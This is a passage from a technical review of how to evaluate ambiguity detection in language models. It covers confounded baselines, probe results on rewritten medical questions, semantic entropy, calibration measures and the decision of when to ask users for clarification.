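Such baselines can do surprisingly well. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), which studied people asking chatbots for advice, found that word count alone detected poorly articulated prompts with an AUROC of 0.87. Length didn't fully explain how models responded to these prompts, though, because the models still responded differently to them than to clearer prompts within each of five length bands. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) studied pairs of sentences in which the second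 follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one large dataset, a classifier that used only the second sentence got two-thirds of the labels right, against about one-third for guessing. The crowdworkers who wrote those sentences had taken shortcuts, such as using generic words like "animal" in sentences that had to follow from the first.

A question's source can also predict whether it is labeled ambiguous. Lee and colleagues, who argue that varied answers don't always indicate ambiguity, built the QuireQA benchmark from four collections. Of the 1,611 web searches from ORCAS, 1,514 are ambiguous, and many of these are fragments such as "what is the". Almost all the instructions from Dolly, which people wrote for training chatbots, are clear (1,009 of 1,013). The other two collections are more mixed, with 25% and 79% of their questions ambiguous.

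A baseline that scored each question by the share of ambiguous questions in its source would have an AUROC of 0.92, by my calculation from these counts. Labeling every question from the two mostly ambiguous sources as ambiguous, and the rest as clear, would give an F1 of 86 for ambiguous questions and 88 for clear ones. Lee and colleagues' detector, tested on a tenth of the data, got 89 and 90. The labels may all be correct, and the detector may well respond to ambiguity, but a pooled result on this benchmark is weak evidence that it does. Results for each source would be more informative.

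If the groups differ in length, the tester can match them on length before scoring them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The test prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the ordinary ones 113, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting length. The paper therefore divided the test prompts into 30 length bands and drew the same number of ordinary prompts for each band, which left 1,076 of each kind with similar lengths.

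### Near-perfect scores on medical questions

The results in *Mind the Ambiguity* show why such baselines matter. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite clear questions from three medical exam datasets to make them vaguer. The resulting dataset, CV-MedBench, has 5,029 test questions, each in a clear and a vague version. Their linear classifier, AU-Probe ("AU" stands for aleatoric uncertainty), uses the activations at the last token of the prompt. They trained it on 960 questions, half of them clear, and chose the layer where it best separated clear questions from vague ones.

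| Model | AU-Probe, CV-MedQA | AU-Probe, CV-MedMCQA | AU-Probe, CV-MedExQA | Semantic entropy, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.887 | 0.56–0.58 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.53–0.61 |
| BioMistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.45–0.62 |

The probe also did well on questions unlike those in its training data. CV-MedExQA, which covers less common specialties such as biomedical engineering, was never used for training. When Liu and colleagues trained the probe on only one of the other two sets and tested it on the rest, the lowest AUROC was 0.86. With Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was always at least 0.99.

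Liu and colleagues' two versions of a question probably differ in more than ambiguity, although they write that the versions "differ only in ambiguity level". Their instructions allowed GPT-4o to leave out important background, replace precise words with general ones, or add a mild contradiction. Leaving out background tends to shorten a question, and general words change its vocabulary. Contradiction isn't a kind of ambiguity. One example in the instructions describes a newborn with "a very high bilirubin level that is probably not serious" and asks what to do, which is confusing but has only one plausible reading.

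In the sample pair that Liu and colleagues print, the clear version has 95 words and the vague one has 37. The vague version omits the woman's age, temperature, blood pressure and pulse, all of which the clear version gives. Length may be a weaker clue to vagueness elsewhere, since only two of the six rewrites in the instructions are shorter than their originals. Numerals look more reliable, since four of those six originals contain one and none of the rewrites do. On those twelve texts, a baseline that flagged every question without a numeral would have an AUROC of 0.83.

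Liu and colleagues compared the probe with six uncertainty scores, but not with question length or words alone. The probe's 0.99 on CV-MedQA would be poor evidence that the activations represent ambiguity if word count reached 0.95. If word count reached only 0.60, length could not explain the result, though vocabulary still might. The fairest comparison would be a words-only classifier trained on the same 960 questions.

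The tests on new datasets don't remove the problem. The medical subjects differed, but GPT-4o rewrote the questions in all three sets using the same instructions. A probe that had learned to recognise GPT-4o's vague style would also pass these tests.

Two people also checked 200 of the rewrites. They judged that 97.5% kept the medical topic, 96% were ambiguous and 99% were fluent. This suggests the labels are mostly reliable, although the check counted contradictions as ambiguity. It didn't cover whether the two versions differed in other ways.

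Liu and colleagues report that accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points when they replaced each question the probe flagged with its clear version. But every question in that test was vague, so flagging all of them would probably have worked at least as well.

Better evidence comes from one question that GPT-4o had not rewritten, in which a user asked about an itchy rash. The probe's score fell from 0.82 to 0.39 once the user explained that the rash had appeared after they tried a new lotion, but this also lengthened the question from 16 words to 33.

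To help separate ambiguity from wording, GPT-4o could write a control version of each clear question in short, plain language, keeping every detail that affects the answer. The probe should give these versions low scores if it responds to ambiguity, but score them almost as high as the vague versions if it responds to style or length.

### Matched pairs and pooled ranking

CV-MedBench pairs each vague question with a clear one on the same subject. A tester can check whether each vague question gets a higher uncertainty score than its partner, or pool all the questions and compute the usual AUROC. The two methods can give very different results.

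| Scores (ambiguous, clear) | Pairs in the right order | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5), (1.0, 0.9), (0.2, 0.1) | 3 of 3 | 0.67 |
| (0.5, 0.6), (0.3, 0.4), (0.7, 0.1) | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |

In the first row, every ambiguous question scores higher than its clear partner. But the ambiguous question at 0.6 scores below another pair's clear question at 0.9, and the ambiguous question at 0.2 scores below the clear questions at 0.5 and 0.9, so only six of the nine possible comparisons are correct. The scores depend more on the subject than on the ambiguity. In the second row, the pooled AUROC is the same, although two of the three pairs are in the wrong order.

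The share of pairs in the right order is better for testing whether a score responds to a change in the question, since the subject stays the same, while pooled AUROC is better for judging a system that has to choose among unrelated questions. A system would need a cut-off of 0.2 to catch all three ambiguous questions in the first row, and would then also flag two of the three clear ones.

Each pair counts as one observation. If 80 of 100 pairs are in the right order, the standard error is 0.04, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. A tester who bootstraps the pooled AUROC should resample whole pairs, as with any family of questions. If a probe needs training, all versions of a question should go into the same data split.

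*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) looks for a representation of ambiguity inside language models. It uses ambiguous sentences from AmbiEnt, each paired with a rewrite that settles the meaning. It subtracts the activations for the clear sentence from those for the ambiguous one and averages the differences over many pairs. Subtraction cancels what the two sentences share, such as their topic, but any difference that rewriting usually introduces remains. If the clear versions tend to be longer, for example, the average difference will partly reflect length.

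Nikas and colleagues then asked a model whether a sentence was ambiguous, and measured how its answer changed when they added this average difference to its activations or subtracted it. A change that merely made "yes" more likely would have the same effect on both sentences in a pair, so they looked for a larger effect on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones. They found one in the lower-middle layers, though they call it weak. The comparison guards against a general push towards "yes", but the ambiguous and clear sentences still differ in wording.

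### Does the score fall after a clarification?

Hou and colleagues used the same idea in what they call a monotonicity check of ICE. They computed its ambiguity score for the ambiguous inputs in AmbigQA and AmbigInst, and then for the clarified versions. If ICE measures ambiguity, the score should be much lower for the clarified versions. The average dropped significantly on both datasets.

This is useful evidence because the drop can't be explained by a general difference in subject or source between ambiguous and clear questions, since the subject stays roughly the same. But adding a clarification also changes the wording and usually makes the question longer, so any score that is lower for longer questions would also pass the check.

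ICE has a further problem because Hou and colleagues used the same prompt to write the clarifications in both rounds. A model that has just added "the 1967 film" to a question may produce no further clarifications, which would make the second score low even if the question is still ambiguous in a way the model didn't detect. Clarifications written by people would avoid this.

The check also needs a control for added words. "Who voiced the snake in Disney's *The Jungle Book*?" is longer than the original question but just as ambiguous, because the 1967 and 2016 films are both Disney films. A score that tracks ambiguity should fall when the question names the 1967 film and stay about the same when it names Disney. For every question, the tester could write one version with a clarifying addition and another with an equally long addition that leaves the question ambiguous, then compare how much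 each changes the score.

A tester should also choose the questions by their labels, as Hou and colleagues did, and not by their first scores. Some very high scores are high partly by chance, because they come from small samples of answers. If the tester chose the questions with the highest scores and measured them again, their scores would tend to fall even without a clarification.

The objection about wording is more serious for probes trained to tell original questions from clarified ones. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained such probes in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*. The probes were right more than 90% of the time on AmbigQA. In one pair, the clarified question adds "NBA" to the original, which asks about the 2018 All-Star game. Staliūnaitė and colleagues object that the clarified questions differ systematically from the originals in surface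 features. They point out that the signal is already strong in early layers, which mostly handle words, and suggest that the probes detected wording.

### Trained probes and untrained scores

AU-Probe's AUROC of 0.99 and semantic entropy's 0.55 come from the same medical questions but measure different things about the model. Training fits a probe to whatever best separates the labelled groups. If the vague questions in the training data are shorter, contain fewer numerals or share GPT-4o's style, the probe can use those differences. Its success shows that the activations contain something that correlates with the label, which might be ambiguity.

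Semantic entropy has a fixed formula that isn't fitted to the labels, so it can't learn the quirks of a dataset as a trained probe can. A high AUROC would therefore be stronger evidence that the model's uncertainty rises with ambiguity. Confounders can still affect scores with fixed formulas. Hard questions raise semantic entropy, and long answers lower sequence probability. But a score's formula suggests which confounders to check, whereas a trained probe could be using almost anything in the text.

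A low AUROC for an untrained score also needs careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues' models chose among four candidate answers, which may have limited how much their answers could vary, even on a vague question. A probe could also detect ambiguity that doesn't affect a model's answers.

ICE falls in between because its formula is fixed, but both of its clarification models were given examples, in training or in the prompt. Those examples could have conveyed what AmbigQA's annotators tended to regard as ambiguous, information that was not available to semantic entropy.

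A tester can check whether a trained probe has learned more than patterns specific to one dataset by training it on rewritten medical questions and testing it on questions that people wrote and labelled independently, such as AmbigQA's. The new clear and ambiguous questions should come from the same source and be similar in length. If the probe's AUROC falls close to 0.5, its success on the medical questions probably came from GPT-4o's rewriting or from a kind of vagueness peculiar to medicine. If it stays well above the length-only and words-only baselines, ambiguity is a much better explanation.

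## Degrees of ambiguity, probabilities and the decision to ask

AUROC treats all ambiguous questions alike. "What's the capital?", with no country named, counts the same as "Where is the world cup going to be?", which most people would read as asking for the host country. AUROC also doesn't give the probability that a particular question is ambiguous, or determine whether asking the user to clarify is worth the interruption.

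### Ranking by degree of ambiguity

Suppose ten readers each say which of four questions they would need clarified before answering. The last column gives the discrete semantic entropy of ten answers from a model that usually assumes "the capital" means Washington.

| Question | Readers who need clarification | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What's the capital? | 10 | 0.33 |
| What is the capital of Georgia? | 6 | 0.67 |
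| Where is the world cup going to be? | 2 | 0.50 |
| What is the capital of France? | 0 | 0 |

The concordance statistic extends AUROC to graded labels like these. It is the chance that, of two random questions with different labels, the one with the higher label also has the higher score, with tied scores counting half. With only two labels, it is the same as AUROC. Here four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the concordance is 0.67. Both misordered pairs include "What's the capital?", whose score is too low.

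If the tester used a vote cutoff to divide the questions into ambiguous and clear, the AUROC would depend on the cutoff. It would be 1 if a single vote made a question ambiguous, 0.75 if it took five votes, and 0.33 if it took eight. Concordance uses all the labels, so the tester doesn't have to choose a cutoff.

Rank correlations measure much the same thing on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is what chance would give. Kendall's tau subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order, which gives (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Without ties, it is twice the concordance minus one. Spearman's correlation compares each question's rank by label with its rank by score, so a question far out of place lowers it more than one slightly out of place. It is 0.40 here.

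Graded labels from small panels are noisy. If 50% of readers would want clarification of one question and 60% of another, panels of ten would rank the two in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. A tester can use larger panels or leave out pairs with similar labels. Liu and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels for training AU-Probe, their classifier on a model's activations, partly because annotators disagree about fine gradations. They still expect its output, a number between 0 and 1, to reflect degrees of ambiguity. AUROC can't confirm this because it only compares ambiguous questions with clear ones.

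### Answer frequencies from Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues built two datasets with graded labels of a different kind, which estimate how probable each correct answer is. They started from AmbigQA and from MAQA, a collection of questions with several correct answers, and added the estimates as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 mini reworded each question to ask for a single answer. "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
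2. The same model picked a keyword from the question, such as "Apple" for a question about who founded the company.
3. A program searched English Wikipedia, split into about 65 million short passages, for passages containing both the keyword and an accepted answer.
4. Another language model checked whether each passage stated the fact. A passage that only calls Steve Jobs the CEO of Apple doesn't count as saying he founded it.
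5. Each answer's share of the remaining passages became its probability. Tomov and colleagues dropped questions for which any accepted answer had no passages.

The question about a princess in *Frozen* had 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 and an entropy of 0.63 nats. In the finished datasets, MAQA* has 468 questions with an average entropy of 1.11 nats, and AmbigQA* has 2,553 with an average of 0.64 nats.

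They then tested whether uncertainty scores rank questions by epistemic uncertainty, again defined as how far the model's distribution of answers is from the true one. The table gives the concordance for semantic entropy. TriviaQA, the comparison set, has one correct answer per question.

| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
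| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

With a score of 0.52, semantic entropy was barely better than chance at picking out the questions on which Llama's answers were furthest from the Wikipedia frequencies. Even a perfect measure of ambiguity could score about 0.5 on this test, so the result doesn't show that semantic entropy ranks ambiguity at chance level.

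The drop grew with model size. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, concordance rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. According to Tomov and colleagues, small models often don't know any of the answers, and their guesses raise both entropy and epistemic uncertainty. Larger models guess less, so the two are less closely linked.

### Are text frequencies the true distribution?

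The case for using Wikipedia is that language models learn from text, so an ideal model would reproduce the frequencies in its training data. Tomov and colleagues cite evidence that models' answer probabilities correlate with these frequencies, but acknowledge that nobody has shown models converge to them as data grows. Counts from two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, gave distributions similar to Wikipedia's. With those counts, semantic entropy's concordance for Gemma 3-12B on AmbigQA* was 0.65 and 0.60, close to the 0.66 with Wikipedia. When Tomov and colleagues treated the Wikipedia counts as noisy estimates, concordance fell further, to as low as 0.56.

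These checks make it unlikely that the result is a quirk of Wikipedia. They don't establish that frequency in text is the right target, because all three collections measure how often people write about something. Wikipedia could mention one diabetes drug more often than another because it has a longer history, even if doctors don't prescribe it more often. The *Frozen* question also gives no reason to treat Elsa as twice as correct as Anna.

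The choice of target affects the results. Suppose a model has learned about both princesses but always answers "Elsa". Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any answer that never appears in the model's samples, so this model's epistemic uncertainty would be about 0.89 nats. A model that gives the only correct answer to a quiz question a probability of 0.41 would have the same epistemic uncertainty. The first model isn't ignorant in any ordinary sense, but its semantic entropy of zero would count as a failure to detect ignorance. Such cases are probably common among instruction-tuned models, whose entropy was zero on most questions. But they can't fully explain the fall in concordance, because it was about as large for the base models, which hadn't been instruction-tuned.

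The entropies of the Wikipedia distributions could serve as graded labels for aleatoric uncertainty. A tester would then compute an uncertainty score's concordance with these entropies instead of with the model's epistemic uncertainty. But the entropies measure how widely correct answers spread, and the *Frozen* question gets 0.63 nats even though it has only one reading. The rewording makes this problem worse, because any of the correct answers will do when a question asks for "one". To grade ambiguity, a tester would have to keep the original wording, select questions whose answers belong to different readings, and add clear questions with an entropy of zero.

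The weights would still be doubtful, since you can't tell which Georgia people ask about by counting passages about Tbilisi and Atlanta. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, estimated intentions more directly. They took the answers that annotators had given to the same questions before AmbigQA existed, and matched each answer to one of AmbigQA's readings. The annotators hadn't typed the questions themselves, but they had at least tried to answer them.

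### Probabilities of ambiguity

A designer who wants to weigh the cost of asking needs a probability that the question is ambiguous, and the probability has to be accurate. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across bins that Cole and colleagues used for answers, here between the predicted probability and the share of questions that are actually ambiguous:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |average predictionₖ − share ambiguousₖ|,

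where bin k holds nₖ of the n questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction p and the label y, which is 1 for an ambiguous question and 0 for a clear one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both. The next table shows them for three sets of predictions on a test set where half the questions are ambiguous.

| Predictions | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
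|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every question | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 for ambiguous, 0.2 for clear | 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 for ambiguous, 0.2 for clear | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Unlike ECE, the Brier score rewards separation between the groups as well as accurate probabilities, so it favours the third row.

Neither measure applies to raw semantic entropy, which isn't a probability. Dividing it by the maximum possible entropy puts it between 0 and 1 but doesn't make it a probability. A tester can convert it by using separate labelled questions to fit a curve from entropy to the share of questions that are ambiguous. The ECE then describes the entropy and the curve together.

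Liu and colleagues report all three measures for AU-Probe and several other scores. These are the results for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B on CV-MedQA, one of their sets of clear and vague medical questions. SAR is related to semantic entropy and uses degrees of similarity between answers.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-Probe | 0.998 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
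| SAR | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

SAR has the lowest calibration error, although it hardly separates the two groups. Exactly half the questions are ambiguous, so a score that stays near 0.5 will look well calibrated. SAR's Brier score is slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 0.5 every time. AU-Probe ranks the questions almost perfectly, so its probabilities should be close to 0 or 1. Its calibration error of 0.19 could come from predicting, say, 0.81 for ambiguous questions and 0.19 for clear ones.

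AU-Probe's problem is much easier to fix, because a fitted curve could stretch its outputs towards 0 and 1 without changing their order. Fitting a curve to SAR's scores would give predictions of roughly 0.5 for almost every question. The comparison is also a little unfair, because SAR and semantic entropy aren't designed as probabilities of ambiguity and their calibration errors depend on how the tester scales them. AU-Probe's near-perfect ranking may be partly due to the wording of the vague questions, which would make its probabilities unreliable elsewhere.

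Calibration also depends on how common ambiguous questions are. If a probe is calibrated on a balanced set but only one in ten real questions is ambiguous, its probabilities will be too high. Dividing the odds by nine corrects this, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.5 and 0.5 becomes 0.1. The correction assumes that the real ambiguous and clear questions are otherwise like those in the balanced set.

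### When asking is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that a question is ambiguous, c the cost of asking the user to clarify, and L the loss from answering an ambiguous question without asking. Answering straight away has an expected cost of pL. Asking costs c whether or not the question is ambiguous. So the system should ask when

p > c/L.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) scores shopping dialogues in which a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" when several jackets are in view. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question the system asks loses 0.1. With two equally likely jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the jacket earns 0.9. L is therefore 1, and the system should ask if the chance of ambiguity is above 10%. With four equally likely jackets, guessing averages −0.5, L is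 1.5, and the threshold drops to about 7%, provided one question is still enough.

If the scoring penalizes only needless questions, as CLAM's does, the expected penalty for asking is (1 − p)c and the threshold becomes c/(c + L). With CLAM's penalty of 0.2 and an L of 1, the threshold is 17% instead of 20%.

Liu and colleagues' medical system asks a clarifying question when AU-Probe's output is above 0.5. They tried five thresholds and kept the one that classified the most questions correctly. By the formula, a threshold of 0.5 means that answering an ambiguous medical question without asking is only twice as bad as the nuisance of a clarifying question. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.05. Liu and colleagues note that a designer can lower the threshold to catch more ambiguous questions.

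A designer can apply the same reasoning to a score that isn't a probability, such as semantic entropy, by trying every cut-off on labelled questions and keeping the one with the lowest total penalty. The labelled questions need to include a realistic share of ambiguous ones, or the cut-off will be wrong for actual users.

The harder problem is that L varies between ambiguous questions. Zhang and Choi point out that "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia. A system could be certain that this sentence has two readings and still be right not to ask. When they weighted all the readings of AmbigQA's questions equally, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 22.7% to 40.8%. When they used the readings suggested by the earlier annotators' answers, clarification raised accuracy by only 10 points, from 51.8% to 61.8%, because GPT-3 had often already picked the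 intended reading.

Clarification also doesn't help if the model can't answer the question as the user meant it. Zhang and Choi therefore want a score that predicts how much clarification will improve the answer. This score should be high only when the question is ambiguous and the model has the relevant knowledge, so a good ambiguity score may predict the improvement poorly when the model is weak.

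Sometimes a system can answer every reading of a question instead of choosing one or asking. If the question is about the capital of Georgia, "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the state" takes hardly longer to read than a clarifying question. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, found that people take this into account. They asked 125 participants to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. Uncertainty about whether the customer wanted alcohol made participants more likely to ask when there were eight drinks, but more likely to list them all when there were four. Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this by expected regret, the average amount someone stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. When a complete answer is short, expected regret stays low even if the customer's wishes are very uncertain.

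In their second experiment, participants rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction, such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets. Ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was some uncertainty, but no further when there was more. More serious potential mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door, added about 4 points. So people considered how serious a mistake would be, though less than the formula might suggest. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) likewise found that people didn't commonly ask for clarification when language was ambiguous, and that most of the ambiguity seemed to be deliberate, to save effort.

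*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single L with an estimate for each request. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might mean and weight them by plausibility. It then simulates the user's reply to a clarifying question, estimates how good the answer would be afterwards, and subtracts a penalty for the exchange. The system asks only if the result is better than answering now. On ambiguous questions from CondAmbigQA, REVOIR's answers were about as good as those of a system that kept asking until its entropy over the user's intentions fell below a threshold, and REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked less, because a correction supplies the same information. The users were language models and all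 the questions were ambiguous, so this test doesn't measure how often REVOIR would bother people whose requests were already clear.

### A fixed rate of asking

A designer who can't estimate c and L may still know how often users will tolerate a clarifying question. A tester can then flag that share of questions, starting with the highest uncertainty scores, and report recall, the share of ambiguous questions that were flagged. If 100 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous and the system may ask about 100, flagging 60 of the ambiguous ones gives a recall of 60%, compared with an average of 10% for choosing at random.

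The best possible recall at a fixed asking rate depends on how common ambiguous questions are. On a balanced test set, where half the questions are ambiguous, a system that asks for clarification on 10% of questions can't catch more than 20% of the ambiguous ones, however good its score is. Testers should therefore report this ceiling alongside recall, or first reweight the set to a realistic share of ambiguous questions.

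Zhang and Choi use a version of this measure that counts improved answers instead of ambiguous questions caught. They let a system clarify 10%, 20% or 30% of its inputs and report the share of the total possible accuracy gain it achieves. In a translation task with GPT-3, one score had an AUROC of only 0.37 for predicting which inputs would benefit. But clarifying the 30% of inputs it ranked highest achieved 37% of the possible gain, more than with any of the other three scores and somewhat more than the 30% expected from random choice. The score's mistakes must have been mostly lower in the ranking, which a system that rarely asks doesn't use.

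Ties complicate the measure, and they are common when entropy is computed from ten samples. If 70% of questions have an entropy of zero and the system may ask for clarification on 40%, it has to choose a quarter of that 40% arbitrarily from the zero-entropy questions. The tester should average over many random choices, or the order of the questions in the file will affect the result.

### Scoring what the system does

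The last option is to let the system answer or ask and to score its behaviour. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, distinguish five outcomes. On an ambiguous question, the system can ask (A) or answer (B). On a clear one, it can answer correctly (C), answer wrongly (D) or ask needlessly (E). They compute two F1 scores:

| | Precision | Recall |
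|---|---|---|
| F1 for clear questions | C / (B + C + D) | C / (C + D + E) |
| F1 for ambiguity | A / (A + E) | A / (A + B) |

Reporting both exposes systems that always do the same thing. Suppose a test set has 500 ambiguous and 500 clear questions, and the model knows the answers to 60% of the clear ones. The selective system in the last row asks about 70% of the ambiguous questions and 20% of the clear ones, whether or not it knows the answers.

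| System | F1 for clear questions | F1 for ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0.67 |
| Selective | 0.46 | 0.74 |

Kim and colleagues' results include examples of both extremes. On 1,000 questions, half of which GPT-4o had made ambiguous, Llama 2 13B with an ordinary prompt scored 28 out of 100 on clear questions and 0 on ambiguity. When the prompt told it to point out ambiguous questions, it scored 5 and 65. The 65 is unimpressive given the 5 on clear questions, and it is slightly below the 67 for always asking. After training on questions that it seemed to find ambiguous, the model scored 54 on clear questions and 79 on ambiguity.

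The F1 for clear questions also depends on how much the model knows, so it can rise without the model getting better at detecting ambiguity. For trained models, Kim and colleagues add a more specific measure, the share of clear questions that a model answered correctly before training but asks to clarify afterward.

Neither F1 score accounts for how much harm each kind of mistake does. If c is 0.1 and L is 1, the selective system would ask for clarification on 450 questions and leave 150 ambiguous ones unclarified, for a total loss of 45 + 150 = 195. Always asking would have a total loss of only 100, even though it does worse on both F1 scores. If 100 of the 1,000 questions were ambiguous instead of 500, the loss from always asking would still be 100, but the selective system's would be 55.

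## What tests on labelled questions have found

Most published tests use AmbigQA. Scores computed from a model's repeated answers have ranked AmbigQA's ambiguous questions above its clear ones little better than chance. Scores that compare answers under different clarifications have mostly had AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.7, and classifiers trained on AmbigQA's labels have reached about 0.7.

In the table, "not given" means that the figure isn't in the paper's main text, and a dash means that the paper didn't test that score. The approximate shares follow from other figures in the same papers. All the questions come from AmbigQA except those in the first row.

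| Test | Model answering | Questions | Share ambiguous | Semantic entropy | ICE | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | 400, Ambiguous TriviaQA | 50% | – | – | Asking directly: high, in a chart without figures |
| Cole and colleagues | PaLM | Not given | 53% | – | – | AUROC not given; accuracy 58% |
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 | Not given | 0.55 | 0.72 | ICE with human-written clarifications: 0.90 |
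| Walha and colleagues | Phi-4 | 200 | Not given | 0.53 | 0.63 | Spectral Uncertainty: 0.69 |
| Walha and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 200 | Not given | 0.46 | 0.60 | Spectral Uncertainty: 0.60 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4 | 200 | About 51% | 0.57 | 0.61 | ShaQ: 0.66 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 200 | About 51% | – | 0.65 | ShaQ: 0.64 |
| Staliūnaitė and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 2,002 | About 44% | 0.54 | – | Trained classifier: 0.72 |
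| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 500, with a passage | Not given | 0.49 | – | Rule-based rewording: 0.63 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 500, with a passage | Not given | 0.56 | – | Rule-based rewording: 0.50 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 500, with a passage | Not given | 0.56 | – | Rule-based rewording: 0.52 |

### Constructed ambiguities and natural ones

The earliest results looked much better. For CLAM, in 2022, Kuhn and colleagues made 200 clear quiz questions ambiguous by replacing a name with a pronoun or a specific phrase with a broader one. "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" They showed the model five labelled examples and asked it directly whether each question was ambiguous. This separated the ambiguous questions from the clear ones well.

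A pronoun that refers to nobody is an easy clue, though. Two of the five examples in the prompt were ambiguous, and their phrases "this ocean" and "the multinational corporation" illustrated the same method that produced the test questions. A baseline that flagged unexplained pronouns and the word "this" might have done well too. Such clues would explain less of CLAM's success on ClariQ, a set of real search queries that people had graded by how much clarification they needed.

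Asking directly has worked much less well on AmbigQA. Hou and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.55 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Lee and colleagues got 0.52 with GPT-4. Their prompt contained no labelled examples, which may explain some of the gap, but the questions probably explain more, since many of AmbigQA's second interpretations only become apparent after some reading on Wikipedia. Kuhn and colleagues cited this subtlety as a reason to prefer their own dataset. Making the model reason about ambiguity before it responds seems to help a little. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it raised the average AUROC over four datasets from 0.49 to 0.57 for Qwen models and from 0.53 to 0.59 for Llama and its visual counterpart.

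Cole and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to predict AmbigQA's labels in this way. Their best method was 58% accurate, which for a yes-or-no predictor corresponds to an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on how its errors divide between ambiguous and clear questions. They left out SituatedQA because its questions tend to follow templates in which a time or place is missing, so a detector could succeed by recognising the template.

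### Scores from repeated answers

Semantic entropy's AUROCs on AmbigQA range from 0.46 to 0.57, and simpler counts do about as well. In Hou and colleagues' test, the number of distinct answers scored 0.58, disagreement with the greedy answer 0.59, and semantic entropy 0.55. In Lee and colleagues' test with GPT-4, both counts scored 0.61 and semantic entropy 0.57. These gaps are too small to mean much with 200 questions, but there is no sign that grouping answers by meaning helps to detect ambiguity.

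Drawing more answers doesn't help much either. When Walha and colleagues increased the number of answers per question from 10 to 57, semantic entropy's AUROC with Phi-4 rose from 0.53 to 0.55.

The most precise estimate comes from Staliūnaitė and colleagues, who used 2,002 questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, each of their six uncertainty scores had an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55, with a 95% margin of about ±0.03. That is reliably better than chance but of little practical use. Difficulty alone could produce an AUROC of this size.

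When Chen and colleagues gave the models a Wikipedia passage with each question, semantic entropy and two related scores had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56. A passage may make the answers more consistent by supporting one reading of the question. These results therefore apply more to systems that look things up before answering than to models working from memory.

### Spectral Uncertainty

Spectral Uncertainty, the method of Walha and colleagues, keeps ICE's subtraction but replaces the grouping of answers with degrees of similarity:

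1. GPT-4o writes up to ten clarifications of the question, and the model under test answers each one ten times.
2. An embedding model turns every answer into a list of numbers, and a formula gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1.
3. These similarities form a square table, which the tester divides by the number of answers. The table's eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can stand in for the probabilities in the entropy formula.
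4. The ambiguity score is the entropy of all the answers together minus the average entropy under each clarification.

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers have nothing in common (s = 0), both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats, as it would be for two groups. If the similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33 nats.

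With Phi-4, the method got an AUROC of 0.69 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.63 for ICE. The advantage was smaller with most other models and averaged two points across five models. With the largest Qwen3 model, ICE scored slightly higher.

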